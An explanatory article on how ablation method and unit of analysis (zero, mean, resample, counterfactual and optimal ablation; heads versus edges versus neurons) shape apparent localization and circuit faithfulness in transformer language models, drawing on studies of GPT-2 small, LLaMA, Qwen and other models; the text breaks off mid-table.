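# How ablation method and unit of analysis shape apparent localization in neural networks

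## What do researchers do when they switch off or swap part of a network?

Researchers use ablation and activation patching to find out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. In an ablation, a researcher overwrites the numbers that one part of the network computes (its activation) with something uninformative, such as zeros, and looks at how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher overwrites them with the numbers the same part computed on a different input. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow.

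Researchers usually switch off or swap part of a network to localize a behaviour, which means finding a small part of the network that the behaviour mostly depends on. Other work builds on these findings. For instance, engineers try to edit a fact or remove a skill by changing only the part that seems to hold it. It therefore matters whether a behaviour appears localized because of how the network works or because of how the experiment was done, and nobody can tell which without knowing exactly what the experiment did.

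### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way layers affect one another.

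The first half of each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head gives a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads within a layer run independently and their outputs add up, so a head is a natural unit to remove. The second half is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads, and 36,864 neurons. A "component" is any part a researcher can intervene on, whether a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

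After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is very nearly a sum too, apart from a rescaling step just before the end. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, uses this to calculate how much each head or MLP layer adds directly to the score of a given word. This calculation leaves out whatever a component contributes through later components, which researchers have to intervene in the network to measure.

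### The indirect object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They chose it because a simple procedure solves it: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts.

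*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and the model gets some of them wrong. Accuracy there is 79.7%, far below the earlier 99.3%, presumably because "Mary" now has to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, not just "John".

Most experiments on the task use a softer score, the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For a sentence nearly identical to the one above, the TransformerLens tutorial gives a logit of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". Since probabilities are exponential in the logits, this difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" e^2.74 ≈ 15 times as probable as "John" (70% against 4.5%). The difference averages 3.55 over the tutorial's eight prompts, ranging from 1.72 to 5.77 on single prompts. Wang and colleagues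 measured an average of 3.56 on their much larger set.

Subtracting one name's logit from the other's filters out effects that don't help the model choose between them. A head that raises the score of every name equally may matter a great deal for English, but it leaves the difference between Mary and John unchanged. The subtraction doesn't remove the model's built-in preference for one name. GPT-2 small adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary" whatever the sentence is, close to a third of the typical effect, so careful experimenters average over pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles.

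### One experiment in three runs

Patching needs a second prompt that matches the first except in the detail under study. For example, the first prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the right answer "John". The original is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Both must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

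Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite that component's activation with the saved clean one. Every later layer then computes from the altered stream.

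The score stays "Mary minus John" throughout. With the average from above, it is 3.55 in the clean run and −3.55 in the corrupted run, since averaging over swapped pairs makes the two mirror images. Suppose that patching some head brings the score up to 1.42 (an invented figure). To compare heads and prompts, researchers rescale:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.42 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.70

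An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Some values fall outside this range because some heads make the right answer less likely.

This calculation can make damage look like recovery. If a patch broke the model so that it scored "Mary" and "John" equally, the logit difference would be 0 and the effect would be 0.50, as if half the behaviour had been restored. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise checking the two logits separately, even though they trust the logit difference more than any other metric.

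A single patch reveals little, so researchers repeat the third run for every component of interest. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda did this for the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time, on a pair of prompts almost identical to the pair here. In the early layers, only the position of the repeated name had an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position, where the model produces its answer. The start and end of this path follow from the setup, because the prompts differ only in that one token and the output depends only on the last position. The experiment also showed that the information moved between these positions without passing through other words, and that most of it moved within two layers.

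The sweep also has a narrow scope, because it follows only information about which name comes second. It cannot reveal how GPT-2 small detects that the sentence calls for a name, since both prompts call for one and the patch doesn't change that. Which components patching finds depends on the corrupted prompt. For example, swapping the two names in the first clause moves Mary but keeps her as the answer, so patching then picks out components sensitive to position. Zhang and Nanda found that when they corrupted the second mention of the subject, patching missed most of the "name movers", three late heads that copy the answer to the output. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

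### The reverse swap, and ablation

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, saving an activation from the corrupted run and inserting it into a run on the clean prompt. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, the clean behaviour depended on the activation that was replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising and the original one denoising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

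Noising and denoising can identify different components as important. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit (a set of components that carries out a behaviour) for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising identifies both words, the head and the neuron, because corrupting any of them spoils the answer. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already contains the result of everything upstream, whereas the head's clean output is still combined with a corrupted "Peace". Someone who ran only the denoising experiment would report that the behaviour is located in one neuron. The reverse can happen when two components are each sufficient and neither is necessary. Denoising then identifies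 both, while noising one at a time identifies neither.

Ablation is a form of noising in which the replacement value doesn't have to come from a matched prompt. The researcher still runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites a component, but the new value can be zeros, the component's average over many inputs, or its activation on some other input. This gives the researcher less control over what information is removed. An activation computed on "The Colosseum is in" can carry the fact that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, but zeros erase all three facts, so a drop in performance could come from losing any of them.

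Replacing an activation with an average falls somewhere between the two. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing each one's activation with its mean over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. This removes information that varies across those sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps information that stays constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name.

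The difference between necessary and sufficient components also appears in current models. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads on which skills such as arithmetic and coding depend. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 784 heads, zeroing five of them cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 60 percentage points. But in preliminary tests, the model performed poorly when they kept the task's heads and removed most others. This is a harsher test of sufficiency than denoising, where the rest of the network keeps running on a nearly identical prompt. A head can pass the denoising test and fail this one, so a claim that a component is sufficient is hard to interpret without knowing which other components were left running.

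### Localization as a number

As measurements, "localized" and "distributed" are two ends of a scale that describes how concentrated the total effect is in a small share of the components. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a frontier between the share of components used and the performance recovered. For any level of performance, there is some smallest set of components that reaches it, and recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

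The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the indirect object task consists of 26 attention heads. When all other heads are ablated, the logit difference falls from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. How localized the behaviour looks depends on how the heads are counted. Wang and colleagues count each head at each token position separately, which puts the circuit at 1.1% of the total, but it includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. The result also concerns only attention heads, because every MLP layer was left in place. When Wang and colleagues removed all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

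A large effect on one task also doesn't show that a component is specific to that task, because some components matter for everything. Bair and colleagues therefore checked four general benchmarks as well, and switching off the five Qwen heads lowered those scores by only about 1 point on average. This is good evidence that mathematics in particular depends on those heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing a single head in the second layer lowered the mathematics score by 81 points, but it also lowered coding by 63 and the general benchmarks by 38, so that head is not specific to mathematics. Localization in the same model was much weaker for coding than for mathematics. Switching off its five top coding heads lowered the score on a test of short Python programs by about 12 points, while switching off its five mathematics heads lowered the GSM8K score by 41.

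*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weight matrices into subcomponents and checks whether each belongs to a single attention head. None does, and most have sizeable weights in several. This suggests that computations run across heads, but the evidence is indirect, as the paper acknowledges, because weights in several heads do not prove that all of those heads contribute to the result.

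Any such share depends on three choices, one of which is the replacement value. The 87% for the indirect object circuit was measured using averages and the 60 points for the Qwen heads using zeros, and there is no reason to expect either figure to stay the same under a different method.

Researchers also choose whether to measure each component's effect or estimate it. Patching takes one run per component, so a sweep over GPT-2 small needs 144 runs for the heads and 36,864 for the neurons for every pair of prompts, and more if token positions are patched separately. Nanda introduced attribution patching to avoid doing so many runs. It estimates all the effects together from a gradient, using two forward passes and one backward pass.

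The last is the unit of analysis, the kind of component into which a study divides the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) divides the same five language models in two ways. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components when divided into heads and whole MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when divided into MLP neurons. One percent of a model's components is therefore at most twelve heads and layers in the first case, and about 2,300 to 3,500 neurons in the second.

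## How much does the replacement value matter?

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value, which the later layers then use in their computation. The choice of that value changes the result a great deal. On the indirect object task, replacing the activation of a typical head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small with zeros does about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the least harmful constant.

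### The replacement values

Write h(x) for a component's activation on input x, and M(x, a) for the model's output on x when a researcher overwrites that activation with a. The ordinary output M(x) is then M(x, h(x)). Each method is a rule for choosing a, where E[...] stands for an average:

- Zero ablation: a = 0.
- Mean ablation: a = E[h(X′)], the average activation over inputs X′ from a reference distribution.
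- Resample ablation: a = h(X′), the activation on one input X′ drawn at random without regard to x.
- Counterfactual ablation: a = h(π(x)), where π turns x into a matched prompt that lacks the information under study.
- Optimal ablation: a = a*, the constant that makes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] as small as possible over the task's inputs X.

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. L measures how far the altered output is from the original. For language models they use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. No formula gives a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They also score every other method by the average of L, which they call the ablation loss gap.

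Counterfactual ablation is the same as the noising patch from a corrupted prompt. It is the only rule on the list whose replacement depends on x. For example, on the indirect object task, π changes the names and keeps the rest of the sentence, so the new activation still contains information about the sentence's template. Li and Janson therefore call it a partial ablation and the other four total ablations.

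Counterfactual ablation disturbs a model less because it uses matched prompts, but the need for matching also limits where researchers can use it. Suppose someone wants to know how a model handles "not" and compares "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so the activation for "a" in the second prompt replaces the one for "city" in the first, and the mismatch continues to the end of the sentence. Misspelled words cause the same problem because they usually split into more tokens than correctly spelled ones.

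### A constant and a deviation

Any activation can be split into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average over the reference distribution and δ(x) is this input's deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and keeps μ. Resample ablation keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with the deviation of another input. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance.

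A small invented network shows how large the difference can be. The correct answer y is +1 or −1, equally often. One head outputs h = 10 + y, so its constant is 10 and its deviation is the answer. The later layers turn this into a margin, which is this network's logit difference:

margin = y(h − 10), plus 4 if h is above 5

The term y(h − 10) uses the answer that the head carries. The other 4 points don't depend on which answer is correct, but the later layers add them only when the head's output is close to its normal value.

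| Replacement | h | Margin if y = +1 | Margin if y = −1 | Average margin | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Opposite answer | 10 − y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Zero ablation lowers the margin by 5 points, but only 1 of those points reflects the information in the head. The other 4 come from losing a constant. This can put heads in the wrong order. If a different head output 3y with no constant, and added y times its output to the margin, zero and mean ablation would both lower the margin by 3. Under zero ablation, the original head would look more important (5 against 3), even though it carries a third as much of the answer.

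Under zero ablation, the network gives −1 every time, with a margin of 10, because zero is far below the normal range and later layers respond to it as an extreme version of −1. The average is 0 because the two answers are equally common and the errors cancel, not because the network is undecided. If three quarters of the answers were +1, the performance drop from zero ablation would double to 10, while the drop from mean ablation would fall slightly, to 0.75.

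Swapping in the opposite answer causes a drop of 2 because it removes the right answer and also supplies the wrong one. Resample ablation would draw the same answer half the time, causing no drop, and the opposite answer the other half, so the average drop would be 1, the same as with mean ablation.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the network would have used. Spoofing is the harm done by information that the replacement inserts. This information may make the network respond as if to a different input, or it may conflict with what the other components carry, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

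Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives probabilities (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for the other. Without the component's information, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), for a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. Copying in the component's activation from the other input removes the same information, but it makes the classifier put all its probability on the wrong answer, so the divergence is infinite.

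In the invented network, swapping in the opposite answer loses one point through deletion and one through spoofing. The four points lost under zero ablation also count as spoofing, though the word fits less well there. Zero doesn't resemble the activation for any particular input, and the later layers never normally receive it.

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than optimal ablation. Let g(a) be the average loss over the task's inputs when the component is fixed at a. In a total ablation, the replacement value may be random but doesn't depend on the input, so the distribution of inputs is the same for every value. The average loss is therefore an average of g over the possible values, which can't be lower than g's minimum. Optimal ablation attains that minimum because a* is defined as the value that minimizes g. The argument fails for counterfactual ablation,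 where the replacement depends on the input.

The theorem gives a way to partly separate the two kinds of damage. The constant a*, zero, the mean and a random resample all contain no information about the particular input, so each deletes everything the component conveyed about it. Lost information therefore can't explain any extra damage from using zero instead of a*. However, as Li and Janson acknowledge, the damage that remains under a* may still include some spoofing, because a component that normally conveys something exact may have no neutral value.

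Mean ablation is already optimal if the rest of the network is linear in the activation and the loss is a squared distance. It did well in the invented network because that network is linear as long as h stays above 5. Suppose instead that the later layers supply the 4 points only when h is within 0.5 of 9 or 11, the two values the head produces. Mean ablation now sets h to 10, which the head never outputs, and the network loses all 5 points. If h is set to 11 instead, the network loses 1 point.

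Transformers are far from linear, so finding out how often mean ablation gives wrong results requires measurement. Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect object task.

| Method | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
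| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about eight ninths of the damage from zeros and two thirds of the damage from the mean does not come from deletion. The last column matters more for localization, because an inflated gap does no harm if every component's gap is inflated equally. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two methods put the 156 components in the same order, but zero ablation reaches only 0.590 with the counterfactual ranking. Switching from zeros to the mean closes most of the distance to that ranking, and using the optimal constant closes some of the rest.

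Li and Janson's zero ablation was also milder than usual because it left the first token position unchanged. They skipped that position because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and so carries no information about the prompt. Heads may attend to it by default when nothing else in the sentence stands out. Many experimenters zero every position, which removes that default as well.

Counterfactual ablation is also imperfect. Li and Janson consider it the best of the older methods because the new activation closely fits the rest of the prompt, but it still inserts names that don't belong there. Its average gap is about eight times that of optimal ablation, yet the two methods nearly agree for the median component, so a few components must account for most of the difference. These are probably heads that carry names, because copying an unrelated name to the output does more harm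 than copying none.

### Can a fitted constant supply the answer?

Because a* is a constant chosen to do well on the task, it could contain the answer if the task is narrow enough. If every answer in the invented network were +1, the head would always output 11. Replacing its output with a constant 11 would change nothing, so the head would seem irrelevant. Mean ablation would give the same result, since the mean is also 11. Zero ablation would show the head's effect, because the margin would fall from 5 to −10.

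Fitting the constant can make this worse. If 90% of the answers are +1, the average margin under a constant h above 5 is 0.8(h − 10) + 4, which rises without limit as h grows. With a constant of 100, the network would answer +1 to everything with very high confidence, and its average margin would be 76, compared with 5 for the intact network.

Li and Janson's definition rules out that kind of cheating because it compares the altered output with the intact model's output, not with the correct answer. An ablated model therefore can't score better than the original. If the invented network is scored by squared distance from the clean margin, the best constant in the 90% case is 10.8, which is the mean. But the safeguard is only partial, because the average margin then falls by 0.36, compared with 1 when the answers were balanced. The constant now supplies the common answer and hurts only the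 rare one.

The objection is weaker on the indirect object task. The names are random, so no constant can indicate which one is correct. A constant can supply what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but mean ablation preserves that too. The correlation of 0.907 is also some evidence against the objection, since the counterfactual values are not fitted.

The fitted constant might also make the network use parts that don't normally contribute to the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this, but argue that a model is unlikely to hold many dormant mechanisms for a complex task because such redundancy would waste capacity. They don't support this with an experiment, and the argument is weak if networks contain components that can compensate for an ablated one.

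The risk should grow with the number of fitted values. Ablating one head in these experiments means fitting 64 numbers for each token position, so the risk is limited. When Li and Janson ablate many connections at once to find circuits, they use one constant per component, the same at every position. They considered a separate constant for every connection but thought it might give the model extra computing capacity.

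Averages can leak information as well. If one prompt in the data is longer than all the others, the average activation at its last position is that prompt's own activation, so mean ablation there removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the late positions before averaging.

### Massive activations

The difference between zeros and averages is most extreme for a handful of numbers in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in many language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers at a middle layer. Their median size is 0.2, but up to four are in the hundreds or thousands. These large values always occupy the same two coordinates of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or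 line break.

These massive activations barely depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. An activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A massive activation is therefore nearly all μ, even more so than the head in the invented network.

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the model run normally from there. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Setting the activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead used the activations' average values from other text, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy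 was 68.94%. As a control, zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did not reduce performance.

Replacing the four activations with their averages shows that they carry essentially no information about the particular text the model is processing. A researcher who had tried only zeros could have reported that the language ability of a model with 7 billion parameters is located in those four numbers. Sun and colleagues found that later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens with massive activations, and that these tokens add nearly the same vector at every position, like a built-in constant. Zeroing the activations removes that constant from the layers above.

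Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models, this time with the special token that normally marks the beginning of a text. Some of their perplexities on the same kind of text were:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10^24 | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10^7 | 4.99 |
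| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean is harmless in every row. The effect of replacing them with zeros ranges from total collapse to almost nothing, even between two sizes of Gemma-2. Falcon-2-11B has massive activations but still works without them, which corrects the earlier picture that they are always indispensable. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would break. Models whose massive activations appear suddenly, stay flat through the middle layers and vanish suddenly tended to degrade more, but there were exceptions.

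This matters for ordinary components too, because something in the network has to write these values. In LLaMA-2-7B, they appear within a single layer, the second. Zeroing the part of that layer that writes them deletes them along with whatever else that part does, and the whole model fails. This could explain why mathematics, coding and general benchmark scores all fell when Bair and colleagues zeroed a second-layer head in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the head's output with an average would help test this explanation.

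### Reasoning heads and factual recall

Averages also have drawbacks, which led one recent study to use zeros instead. Park and colleagues looked for attention heads that become active only after a model is trained further to reason step by step. They compared these "reasoning heads" with "base heads", which were active only in the original model. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, they ablated five heads of each kind with averages and tested the model on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

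Park and colleagues concluded that mean ablation did not distinguish the groups well enough. They attributed this to the reference distribution, because solutions to mathematics problems differ so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that it is unclear what the "average" activation at a given position should represent. They switched to zero ablation, which they describe as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is completely off.

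Zeros did separate the groups, but not consistently. These are the same model's scores with roughly five to ten heads zeroed in each group (AIME is a harder mathematics competition and GPQA a set of graduate-level science questions):

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
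| Base heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Trivia heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning heads matter more on AIME, and the base heads matter more on GPQA and AMC. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, zeroing either the reasoning heads or the base heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3.

A method isn't better just because it separates two groups. The pilot may have failed to separate them because the averages were poor, or because the two groups carry about equally useful information. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, since zeroing a head also removes its constant. The last row is the most suspicious, because heads found with a trivia quiz seem unlikely places for all of a model's mathematics, and a score of exactly 0 on every test looks more like a broken model than a missing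 skill. The pilot with averages didn't include those heads. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

In other cases, the top component survives a change of replacement. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, the attention heads of each layer and the MLP of each layer, and tested them on factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". They overwrote each group's output at the last token only, and scored the damage as

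S = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y))

where Y is the logit difference in the intact model, Y′ is the logit difference after the replacement and Var(Y) is the variance of Y across prompts. The squaring prevents rises and falls from cancelling out, and the division puts all the replacements on one scale. They call the method Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, after a standard technique for finding out which inputs to a model drive its output.

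The first-layer MLP scored highest both when its output was replaced with its output from another prompt (0.170) and when it was replaced with its average output (0.103). The tenth-layer attention was second in both cases, with scores of 0.038 and 0.027. When the replacement came from another prompt, the first-layer MLP stayed well ahead of that attention layer whether the prompt was a close match or a random one.

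On the same prompts, zeroing the first MLP scored about 0.078, which is less damage than averaging it did, so zeroing is not always the harsher choice. One possible reason is that this MLP seems to carry information about the kind of question being asked, such as who owns something or where it is. The effect of the swap fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the other prompt asked the same kind of question about a different subject. An average over many kinds of question matches none of them exactly, and it may disrupt later layers slightly more than zeros do.

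By the ordinary zero-ablation score, the first MLP ranked only ninth of the 24 groups, but it ranked first when Guo and colleagues squared the changes caused by zeroing. The zeros alone therefore can't explain the low rank. It probably arises because the ordinary score averages rises and falls that partly cancel, as the errors of −10 and +10 did in the invented network. So a component's rank can depend on how an experimenter adds up the effects as well as on the replacement.

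Guo and colleagues also tested which ranking was more useful by keeping only the top two groups from each and zeroing the other 22. The model got 70.0% of the factual prompts right with the top two groups from their own method, compared with 57.4% with the top two from zero ablation. But the ranking holds only for this task. On the indirect object task, the pattern reversed for the first MLP, and zeroing it did more damage than swapping in its output from another prompt.

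## Does the choice of ablation decide which circuit is found?

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how well the model still does the task. They call the circuit faithful if the output stays close to that of the full model. Because the test ablates most of the network at once, small details of the procedure can greatly change the score. These details can also change which circuit a researcher finds, since most searches keep whatever scores well under the chosen ablation.

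### Six choices behind one score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define a test of circuit faithfulness. The last column gives the choices behind the 87% score for the indirect object circuit.

| Choice | Options | Indirect object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features | Heads |
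| Component type | Node, edge or path | Node |
| Value | Zero, mean, resample or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Ablate a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run | Ablate a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and related localization, and no two had made the same six choices.

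The component type determines how much of the network a single ablation affects. Ablating a node (a whole component) changes its output for every later component. Ablating an edge changes that output for only one later component. Ablating a path changes one complete chain from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing every path in a large model is usually impractical.

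Counting edges instead of heads also changes how localized a circuit looks. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided GPT-2 small into 32,923 edges, 1,041 of which are in the indirect object circuit. The circuit includes 18% of the model's heads but about 3% of its edges.

What a good circuit should do depends on both the direction and the set. Ablating the circuit in a clean run should destroy performance, while ablating everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean activations should recover performance, while restoring everything else should not. Ablating everything else and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough by itself, but they aren't equally strict. Restoring a circuit's nodes in a corrupted run also lets the clean signal travel along edges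 outside the circuit. Ablating all the outside edges in a clean run prevents that.

### Retesting the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, specifying which heads pass information to which. But they tested it by ablating nodes, which left some edges outside the circuit in place. For example, the heads that mark each word with the word before it could still write directly to the name movers.

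Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead. Their blog post, also titled *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports an average score close to 150%. A score above 100% counts against the circuit because the isolated circuit produces a stronger preference for the right name than the whole model does, so something outside the circuit normally reduces that preference.

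Ablating at every token position instead of only at those outside the circuit also lowered the score. Replacing the means with activations resampled from single prompts lowered it too, though this difference was statistically significant only for nodes.

The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts, and about four were enough to reproduce the 87%. They suggest that a small average still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. This fits the arithmetic of averaging. The error in an average over n independent prompts has a standard deviation 1/√n times that of a single activation, so four prompts only halve it. With one prompt, mean ablation is the same as resample ablation, so enlarging the reference set gradually moves the test from resample ablation to mean ablation.

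The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%, but averaging each prompt's ratio gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues consider the average of ratios more natural, and it gave a substantially higher score.

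However, a single prompt can badly distort the average of ratios. If the full model's difference between the two names is 0.01 on a prompt and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%, and some prompts in the retest scored even higher. The ratio of averages fails only when the model's average difference is close to zero, and on this task that average is 3.56. The ratio of averages is therefore probably the better summary here, provided that researchers also report how much scores vary between prompts.

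Scores vary a lot between prompts. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and prompts with one order of names scored consistently higher than prompts with the other. Near-zero denominators could explain some of this spread, but they can't explain the results in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). That paper measured KL divergence, which involves no such division, and looked for the inputs on which the circuit and the model disagreed most. The indirect object circuit failed to match the model even on some ordinary prompts from its own task.

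### Circuits for docstrings and sports

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in a circuit for docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions. A four-layer model must predict which of the function's arguments the docstring will describe next. In the original test, the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%. The circuit's score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues kept the circuit only at the token positions its discoverers had specified. When they ablated edges, mean ablation gave much higher scores than resample ablation.

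Another circuit, in the model Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all activations outside the circuit with resampled ones instead of means, its accuracy fell to 0%. The resampled activations always came from prompts naming an athlete from a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Means don't favour any one sport, and even a model with every component mean-ablated gets about 33% by chance.

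Some studies correct for chance by subtracting the score of the fully ablated model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If chance is 33% and the full model is perfect, a circuit that answers half the sports questions correctly would score (50 − 33)/(100 − 33) ≈ 25% after correcting for chance. This correction doesn't make different ablations comparable, because the baseline also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. It is 33% with mean activations and 0% with activations resampled from other sports.

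The purpose of the sports circuit analysis was to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything needed to produce the answer. That narrower finding held up, since ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both kinds of replacement.

### What the reference distribution leaves in place

Wang and colleagues took their averages over prompts with three different names because the task's own prompts all repeat a name. An average over those would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which is needed to solve the task. They averaged within each sentence template because the same position might hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

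The table shows what each replacement should do to three pieces of information on this task:

| Replacement | A name comes next | A name is repeated | Which name is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
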